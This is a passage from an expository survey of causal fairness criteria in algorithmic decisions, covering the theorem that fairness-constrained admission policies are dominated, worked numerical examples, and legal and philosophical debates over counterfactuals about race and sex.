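| Counterfactual equalized odds | 750 | 20 | 600 | 130 | 730 | 1,140 |
| A policy that dominates it | 765 | 0 | 600 | 135 | 735 | 1,146 |
| No constraint, λ = 0.25 | 900 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 1,200 |

Every member prefers the second policy to the lottery because it produces more graduates and admits more people from group 1. But it is no member's first choice, since those with λ below 0.4 would most like to admit all the high scorers and those with λ above 0.4 would most like to admit all of group 1.

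A proof that a policy is dominated does not show how much anyone loses. Counterfactual fairness reduces the number of graduates by at least 228, and equalized odds reduces it by only a handful. Counterfactual predictive parity does not reduce it here, because when the college admits all high scorers, every rejected applicant has the same 40% chance of graduating.

### Computing the policies

A college with more types of applicant can find the best fair policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the admission probabilities. The objective adds up each type's number of applicants times its admission probability times its utility. The capacity limit is linear in the unknowns, and so are the equations for counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual equalized odds also gives linear equations, such as this one for applicants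 who would graduate:

(720a + 240b)/960 = (480c + 360d)/840

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, with n types, the college can find the best policy under every definition except predictive parity by solving one linear program, whose variables and constraints grow in number in proportion to n. The constraint for predictive parity contains the product of two unknowns, the number of rejected applicants and the share of them who would have graduated. Fixing the share makes the constraint linear, so the college can solve one program for each possible share and keep the best result.

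The computation is easy once the college knows the joint distribution of covariates and potential outcomes or, for the second family, of real and counterfactual covariates. These distributions are hard to estimate, as earlier sections showed.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness. For almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies one of these definitions is strongly dominated. The result requires stakeholders to agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, although they may weigh diversity differently. It also requires utility to vary smoothly, so that no noticeable fraction of applicants shares a single value.

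"Almost every" has a precise meaning, which Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate in their conference slides with scores that can be low, medium or high. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each possible population is a point in a triangle. The exceptions to the theorem have zero area, as a line does, so a randomly chosen point is an exception with probability zero. When scores are continuous, the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions and no suitable notion of volume, so the theorem uses *prevalence* instead. Roughly, a set of distributions is negligible if there is a finite list of small changes such that, from any starting distribution, almost no combination of them leads into the set.

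The proof for equalized odds has three steps:

1. A policy that is not dominated must use a cut-off in each group, admitting those with higher utility and rejecting the rest. Otherwise the college could swap a worse applicant for a better one from the same group. It must also fill its places, as long as worthwhile applicants remain.
2. Consider only the applicants who would not graduate. Equal admission rates among them tie one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then determines both. At most one candidate policy remains.
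3. This policy must also give equal rates among those who would graduate. Shift a few of these applicants in one group from below the cut-off to above it, and others the opposite way so that the number of places filled stays the same. The candidate policy stays the same, but the rates no longer match, except for one exact size of shift.

The definition imposes more equations than there are cut-offs to adjust. The smoothness assumption matters because, if many applicants are tied at the cut-off utility, the college can also adjust the fraction of them it admits by group and likely outcome. Nilforoshan and colleagues construct a population in which half of all applicants are tied. In that population, an undominated policy satisfies equalized odds, and such a policy still exists after any sufficiently small change to the population.

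Predictive parity imposes fewer equations, so the theorem does not cover it. A separate result shows that it also leads to dominated policies if graduation chances follow certain beta distributions (a common family for probabilities) and are lower on average in the group the college wants to admit more of. This result does not apply to our example, which has only two possible chances of graduating.

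### Why counterfactual fairness leads to a lottery

The lottery in our example follows from a second theorem, proved as follows. Some type of applicant has the highest admission probability. Fairness requires this probability to equal the average admission probability of the types that applicant could have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value being averaged equals the maximum, so all those types have the same highest probability. If every score in the other group was possible for that applicant, everyone in that group has this probability. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group has it too.

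Features that race does not affect are exempt. If the college also knew each applicant's age, and age was unrelated to race, it could admit people by age but still not by test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider this restriction largely an unintended consequence of the mathematics.

They claim the same result for a path-specific version that forbids only the influence of race through educational opportunities and test scores. We do not think this follows from their definition. In their worked example, applicants keep their real race on the direct path to the decision. The argument then establishes equal admission probabilities only within each racial group, so the college could hold a separate lottery for each group, with different odds.

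The lottery result also has an exception. Suppose every applicant would have scored c points more in group 0 than in group 1. A college that sets its cut-off c points higher for group 0 then gives each person the same decision in either group, and it can still select by score. The additive and quantile-matching methods rely on an exception of this kind. With a single score, these methods also fall outside the dominance theorem, which requires a person's utilities in the two groups to have a joint density. They have no joint density when one utility determines the other.

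Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact relationships to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways. The preprocessing methods therefore avoid the lottery only by making an assumption that, as Silva showed, data on individuals cannot confirm.

### The admissions simulation

The paper's simulation has 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, and 50,000 places. Educational opportunities O are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in the majority group and 0 in the target group. Academic preparation P equals O plus standard normal noise. With U for another standard normal noise term, the test score is

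50 + 4O + 4P + OP + 7U

An admitted applicant graduates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−P)). A rejected applicant may graduate elsewhere, with P − 0.5 in place of P in this formula. The college sees only race and test score, and λ is 0.25.

The paper plots the best policy under each definition and finds that all of them are strongly dominated. It gives the results only as a graph, so we calculated some of them from the equations:

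| Policy | Admitted from target group | Graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery for everyone | 16,700 | 30,800 |
| Top half of each group by test score | 16,700 | about 38,500 |
| Two lotteries with the best odds for λ = 0.25 | 33,300 | 27,900 |

Selecting by score within each group produces about 7,700 more graduates than the single lottery, with the same diversity. If applicants keep their real race on the direct path, the path-specific definition allows the college to admit the whole target group and a random quarter of the others (last row). This policy is also dominated, since the college could admit the best quarter of the others instead.

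### Does the theorem apply to fair Q-learning?

Fair Q-learning constrains averages over the whole population. The path-specific part of the theorem, however, requires the constraint to hold separately for at least two values of W, because the proof uses one to fix the cut-offs and another to break the balance. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that policies under definitions such as Nabi and Shpitser's are typically still dominated in accordance with the theorem, but the theorem's assumptions do not hold for effects averaged over everyone.

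Our example shows that such constraints can be harmless. Suppose the average total effect of race on admission must be zero, so that both groups have the same admission rate. The college can admit 750 high scorers from group 0, and 600 high scorers and 150 low scorers from group 1. This policy yields 1,140 graduates, and no other policy improves on it for every member. If only the direct effect must be zero, the college can admit all high scorers, and that policy is also undominated.

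However, fair Q-learning imposes one constraint on the outcome and one on each action, and a few such equations can outnumber the available cut-offs. The same counting argument then suggests that the policy will usually be dominated, although nobody appears to have proved this. If there is also no capacity limit and only one reward function, as in the experiments of Nabi and colleagues, "dominated" means that the policy earns less reward than the best one.

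The way fair Q-learning handles new cases may matter more than its constraint. It averages over G and M, and in our example the test score is a mediator, so all applicants look identical and the college has to draw lots. The outcome is as bad as under counterfactual fairness, although the average constraint did not require this.

### Constraints with a tolerance

In practice, analysts often allow small violations. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018) write in the extended version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the "spirit of the critique" also covers approximate constraints. The theorem itself covers only exact constraints, because its proof relies on exact equations that a tiny change in the population can break.

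How much a tolerance helps depends on the fairness definition. In our example, the policy that dominates equalized odds admits 63.8% and 63.6% of the would-be graduates in the two groups, and 28.3% and 30.5% of the other applicants. A tolerance of 2.2 percentage points would therefore permit an undominated policy. For counterfactual fairness, we solved the linear program with each type's admission probability allowed to differ from its counterfactual average by up to 5 points. High scorers' chances of admission can then exceed low scorers' by at most 13 points in either group, which raises the number of graduates only from 900 to 939.

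This limit depends on how strongly a person's real score predicts their counterfactual one. Let k be how much a high real score raises the chance of a high counterfactual score, and suppose it is the same in both directions. With a tolerance of ε, high scorers' chances can exceed low scorers' by at most 2ε/(1 − k). In our example k is 0.25. If it were 0.9, a tolerance of 5 points would no longer limit the difference. With no tolerance, the college must hold a lottery for either value of k.

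*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) derives optimal decision rules for every level of fairness between none and full. It measures fairness by the average effect of decisions on the members of each group, and it allows goals other than equality, such as making the worse-off group as well off as possible. Before choosing a level of fairness, a decision-maker can use these results to see how much performance would be lost with each increase.

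### Policies with many steps

The theorem concerns a single yes-or-no decision about a fixed population, so it does not cover repeated decisions, where the future population depends on the policy.

Part of the argument carries over to the last decision in a finite sequence. Fixing the earlier decisions also fixes the distribution of cases that reach the last stage. If a different last-stage rule is better for every stakeholder, switching to it while keeping the earlier decisions improves the whole policy. This is not a general result, because the earlier decisions determine the last population and might produce one of the rare populations in which fairness makes no one worse off. The argument does not apply to policies without a final step, such as those learned by the preprocessing methods.

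### Who counts as a stakeholder?

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whose preferences it includes, and its stakeholders do not include applicants. In our example, the lottery admits 750 low scorers and the policy that dominates it admits 180. When places are limited and everybody wants one, no change in admissions can benefit all applicants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast admissions with diabetes screening, where testing one patient does not prevent testing another. In such cases, a constraint can harm some patients without helping any others.

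The committee's utility function also counts graduates only among the students the college admits, and leaves out what rejected applicants would achieve elsewhere. A government might care about the total number of degrees. In the paper's simulation, admission raises the chance of graduating most for applicants of middling preparation and very little for the best prepared. By our calculation, the single lottery adds about 4,300 degrees, compared with 3,900 when the college takes the top half of each group. A stakeholder who counts all degrees would therefore prefer the lottery, even though every committee member prefers the other policy. The theorem does not cover this stakeholder, because they rank applicants within a group differently from the committee.

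The dominating policy must also be one the college can adopt. Under the theorem, a policy is feasible if it admits no more applicants than there are places, but the policies that dominate in our example admit low scorers from group 1 while rejecting high scorers from group 0. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a 2023 decision of the US Supreme Court bars colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. If the college may use only test scores, admitting more high scorers produces more graduates but reduces the number admitted from group 1, so no policy of this kind dominates the lottery.

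### Fairness as a right

A different reply is that the college owes each applicant fairness, whatever the committee would prefer. Imai and Jiang state their principle as a prohibition on discrimination, and Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a notion of individual fairness. If applicants have a right to such treatment, the fact that it reduces the number of graduates does not refute that right. The gain of 30 places for group 1 as a whole does not refute it either, because the 270 low scorers in group 1 who lose their places have not agreed to the exchange.

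The reply is less convincing when the right is a right to a lottery. People who object to racial bias in test scores seldom want colleges to ignore academic preparation. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) gives an example in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems intuitively unfair, and another in which enforcing equalized odds has unintended consequences. The paper proposes checking whether the utility function itself is unfair.

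*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) is the closest recent work to a formal version of the rights reply. It includes the fairness of the procedure among the criteria for comparing policies, and proves that a procedurally fair policy and one that maximises a standard measure of social welfare need not dominate each other. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since a policy that scores highest on one criterion cannot be dominated by one that scores lower on it. The committee's result also follows almost directly from its set-up, because it depends on leaving procedure out of the criteria.

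Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and put the desired outcomes, including diversity, directly into the utility function. They acknowledge that the decision-maker must then estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people want. Legislators have often preferred a fixed rule. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite an Idaho bill, which never passed, that would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups. Anyone can check whether a court meets such a rule, but people have to negotiate the weight on diversity, and those with the least influence may have little say.

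## Whether counterfactuals about race and sex are meaningful, and who chooses the unfair paths

The college's lottery followed from comparing each applicant with the same applicant in another racial group. Several legal scholars and philosophers doubt that this comparison has a definite meaning. If they are right, better data will not help a method that estimates what a person's pain score, test score or file would have been in another group.

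### The objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, criticises the usual way of detecting discrimination in law and social science, which treats race like a drug in a clinical trial. Under this approach, discrimination has occurred if someone "treated" with being Black fares worse than an otherwise identical person "treated" with being white. She argues that this reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour. On the constructivist view of race, those signs matter only because slavery, segregation and immigration law gave the groups their positions in society.

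Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the criticism to causal graphs. We can reconstruct the argument in four steps:

1. G can have an effect of its own in a causal graph only if we can change G and leave the other mechanisms as they are. This property is called modularity.
2. Race and sex are social positions. They consist partly of features that the graph treats as their effects, such as where people live, what they study and how the police treat them.
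3. Nobody can change a thing while leaving everything it consists of unchanged.
4. So G has no separate effect, and "the same person, but of another race" does not describe a definite situation.

To support the second step, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Modularity would imply that all Catholics could start going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. That is absurd, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

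Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to competitive departments. The standard causal analysis holds the department fixed and looks for a direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that mathematics' reputation as a male subject is part of what sex means in our society. We may therefore learn little about whether Berkeley discriminates in our world by asking how it would treat women in a world without that reputation.

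The third step is the weakest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that an individual Catholic can skip Mass and remain Catholic, and say their claim is about the category. But a fairness constraint usually compares individuals within society as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that causal graphs are supposed to describe general relationships, and that an individual's features get their meaning from the category.

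Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also question counterfactuals about race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change, and if they are social constructs, we arguably cannot change them separately from everything else. The remaining option is to treat race as a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They add that the truth of a claim such as "Nora would have received a loan had she not been Latina" depends on which imagined world counts as similar to ours, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

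The critics describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything but race the same, but Kusner and colleagues keep only the noise fixed and let the effects of race change. Their definition therefore doesn't ignore those effects, though critics can still object that some of them are part of race itself rather than caused by it.

### Four replies

Any reply has to account for a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers fictional résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

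Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study perceived race instead of race itself. An experimenter can change what an employer perceives without changing anyone's race. But Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that an employer's perception today cannot explain the qualifications an applicant already has, so if G is perceived race, G does not affect M.

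It is also unclear what a perception of race includes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which Black-sounding names triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. Suppose a prosecutor's files omit criminal records, and the prosecutor assumes one for 60% of Black arrestees and 30% of white ones. If the prosecutor charges 80% of those assumed to have a record and 40% of the others, the charging rates are 64% and 52%. If the files did show records, the gap would disappear among arrestees with the same record. Whether the 12-point gap counts as discrimination depends on whether one holds beliefs about records fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to defend this choice as a moral one, though they do not reject such experiments.

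Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a social construct and propose dividing it into elements. A researcher can then measure the effect of a racial cue, or compare members of one group who differ in a single element. However, a rule can still discriminate when changing each element separately has no effect. Suppose a screener visits a family only if both its name and its neighbourhood are typical of group 1. If a family has neither, changing only its name or only its neighbourhood doesn't lead to a visit, but changing both does.

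Weinberger treats the name as a signal of race, not a part of it. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides how much authenticity is worth, but being authentic is still different from seeming authentic. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test the effect on its price, but a seller can change what buyers are told. Similarly, the experimenter gives the applicant the name they would plausibly have had if they were of another race. Weinberger thus accepts that race is a social construct but denies that it must consist of the signals people use to recognise it.

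Weinberger's method works when there are few signals of race or sex. In one restaging of a 2016 US presidential debate, a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than the real one, partly because he smiled so much. Since people judge smiling differently in men and women, a fair test might have to change the smile too, and then almost everything else. Weinberger accepts that the causal question loses its meaning in such cases. But he argues that giving up causal tests altogether would seriously weaken the law, which has to distinguish rejecting someone because of their race from simply disliking them.

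*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses two causal models instead of one. It treats race as related to names, ancestry and social conditions in the way that red is related to its shades. If a bird is trained to peck at red objects, it pecks at crimson and scarlet ones. We can correctly say that it pecks because an object is red, since changing any red shade to any blue one has the same result. Similarly, changing a person's race means changing enough of their name, ancestry and social conditions to make their race different, and the effect is well defined if all such changes have the same result. If one set of changes raised the chance of a visit by 10 points and another by 30, there would be no single effect of race.

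*Causal agnosticism about race* argues for the more cautious position of suspending judgment, because the conditions for inferring a cause from data often fail for race.

Each reply supports different constraints:

| Reply | What G means | What a method can constrain |
|---|---|---|
| Greiner and Rubin | How a decision-maker perceives a person's race | The direct effect on that decision, and its consequences |
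| Sen and Wasow | One element of race | The effect of that element along any path |
| Weinberger | A social status that people recognise by signals | The direct effect, if the signals are few |
| Mossé and colleagues | A summary of many features | The total effect, if all ways of changing race have similar results |

Fair Q-learning can use the first or third reading for its constraint on actions. Its constraint on outcomes is harder to interpret, because the screener and the court that separates a family each perceive race separately. The preprocessing methods require the pain score that a Hispanic patient would have reported if they were non-Hispanic, and changing a counsellor's perception of the patient does not produce that score. These methods therefore require the fourth reading, or the second with an element that affects reporting, such as the language the program uses to ask about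 pain.

For an automated rule, G can also be read more simply as the label in the database, which anyone can change before running the rule again. But *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) notes that fairness research pays comparatively little attention to how people assign these labels. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 case in which a US judge excluded a study of traffic violations because two observers had decided by sight which drivers were Hispanic. A method that uses such labels limits the influence of an observer's impression.

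### The moral choice in the graph

An analyst who accepts that these counterfactuals are meaningful still has to decide which causal paths to treat as unfair. Nabi and colleagues do not defend any particular choice and look to policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public for input.

Suppose a court decides whom to detain before trial. In the causal graph, race G affects prior convictions M, and both can affect detention A. Convictions were also the mediator in the COMPAS study. The two groups are the same size, and 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have a conviction. In both groups, the risk of reoffending is 0.6 with a conviction and 0.2 without. Preventing an offence has a utility of 4 and detaining someone has a utility of −2, so the expected utility of detention is 0.4 for each person with a conviction and −1.2 for each person without.

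Everyone agrees that race should not affect detention directly, but they disagree about convictions. Some would allow the path through them because convictions predict reoffending equally well in both groups. Others would forbid it because the police patrol group 1's neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more convictions. We calculated the best policy under each view, and under a third that constrains only the total effect:

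| Constraint | Group 0 detained | Group 1 detained | Gain per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule may use convictions but not race | 30% | 60% | 18 |
| The rule may not use race, and the path through convictions must have no effect | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The rule may use both, but the total effect of race must be zero | 30% | 30% | 12 |

Under the first constraint, the court detains everyone with a conviction. Under the second, it must treat everyone alike, so it releases them all. Under the third, it detains everyone with a conviction in group 0 but only half of those in group 1. This offsets the heavier policing, but it treats people with the same record differently because of their race. People who agree on the graph and on every number can therefore want opposite decisions about the same defendant.

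Whoever draws the causal graph also limits which paths can be treated as unfair. If the graph has a single node for convictions, the court must accept or reject the whole path through it. With separate nodes for conduct and policing, the court could permit one influence and forbid the other, but it would need data on offences that the police never discovered.

Phenomenal World (2019) describes the path-specific approach as keeping only the effects along paths "deemed" fair, and asks whether this meets Kohler-Hausmann's objection. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes an action and condemns it. Measuring discrimination therefore requires a moral theory. A list of forbidden paths can express part of such a theory, but no algorithm can check whether it is the right one. Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that designers first answer a set of written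 questions, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted and what harm their choice might do.

Forbidding a path in the graph also leaves its real-world effect in place. Silva gives the example of a business owner who faces prejudice in the local community. A counterfactually fair prediction gives weight to how the business would do without that prejudice, but the real business is still more likely to fail. He suggests that governments, charities or lenders share the cost of failure with the borrower.

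### Is demographic parity enough?

Rosenblatt and Witter claim that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent, and they offer a proof for each direction. The equivalence would be convenient because demographic parity needs no counterfactuals.

Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity is sound if the noise has the same distribution in every group, as the preprocessing methods assume. It fails when a rule uses a variable whose distribution differs between groups even though G does not affect it. Suppose 40% of parents in group 1 and 20% in group 0 are under 25, and the agency visits exactly these parents. Changing a parent's race would not change their age, so the rule is counterfactually fair, yet it visits parents in group 1 at twice the rate.

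For the other direction, they start with any rule that satisfies parity. They define a person's latent variable (a hidden trait that G does not affect) as the rule's decision, and let a new rule return that variable. The decision then cannot change with G. For example, if a college admits the top half of each group, this construction treats "would be admitted" as a fixed trait of each applicant. Silva objects that calling a number a cause does not make it one, and his standardised scores are a counterexample.

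Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem holds because the analyst can invent a causal model to suit the rule, so it does not show that a rule with parity is fair to individuals under the causal process that produced the data.

They also report that two simple parity algorithms outperformed three counterfactual ones in fairness, accuracy and efficiency. But Kusner and colleagues had restricted one of the three to features unaffected by race and sex, while the version tested used every feature except race and sex themselves. Silva calls these two approaches diametrically opposed. A difference in the groups' rates is still a useful warning, because if nothing confounds G, a rule with such a difference cannot satisfy the basic version of counterfactual fairness.

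### Wrong graphs and hidden confounders

Nabi and colleagues assume that the causal model is known. In practice, even the direction of an arrow in the causal graph can be uncertain. Counterfactual fairness forbids a rule based on neighbourhood if race affects where a family lives, but allows it if the neighbourhood instead affects which race officials record. Data on these two variables fit both graphs equally well.

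A hidden confounder can make discrimination disappear from the estimates. In an example we constructed, half the families in each group are in danger. The screener can tell which families these are, but the database does not record it. All families in danger have an earlier report on file. Among the others, no family in group 0 has one, but half of those in group 1 do because neighbours report them more readily. The screener ignores the file and visits with probability 0.1, plus 0.6 if the family is in danger, plus 0.1 if it belongs to group 1.

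| Families | Visit rate, group 0 | Visit rate, group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a report | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Without a report | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

Since half of group 0 have reports, the mediation formula gives a direct effect of 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0. This is below the true direct effect of 0.1 because a report in group 1 is weaker evidence of danger. The formula therefore attributes the whole gap between the groups to the file, a path that the agency may have declared permissible.

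An automated rule that uses only the database cannot react to unrecorded danger, so replacing the screener with one removes this source of error for the rule's decisions. The error remains in estimates of how race or visits affect the children's outcomes.

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In our example, the confounder's effect on visits is 0.6, and among families with the same file, its frequency differs between the two groups by −1/6 on average. The error is the product of these numbers, −0.1. An agency that considers errors of up to 0.1 plausible should report a direct effect between −0.1 and 0.1, not zero. The range depends on judgments about something nobody recorded, but reporting it lets others challenge those judgments. Rosenblatt and Witter mention work by Kilbertus and colleagues on how sensitive counterfactual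 fairness is to unmeasured confounding.

Another option is to calculate bounds that hold for every model compatible with the data. Silva recommends more work on this approach. In the original hotline example, 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have a report on file, and without the direct effect the screener visits with probability 0.1 + 0.4M. If nothing confounds G, we calculate that a group 1 family with a report would have had a probability between 0 and 0.5 of having one if it had been in group 0. Its chance of a visit would then have been between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with its actual chance of 0.5. The rule is therefore unfair to this family by at least 20 percentage points, whatever the distribution of the noise.

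Proving that a rule is fair is much harder. To guarantee a difference of at most 5 points for such families under every compatible model, the agency would have to reduce the weight on the file from 0.4 to 0.05. The file would then have almost no influence on whom the agency visits.
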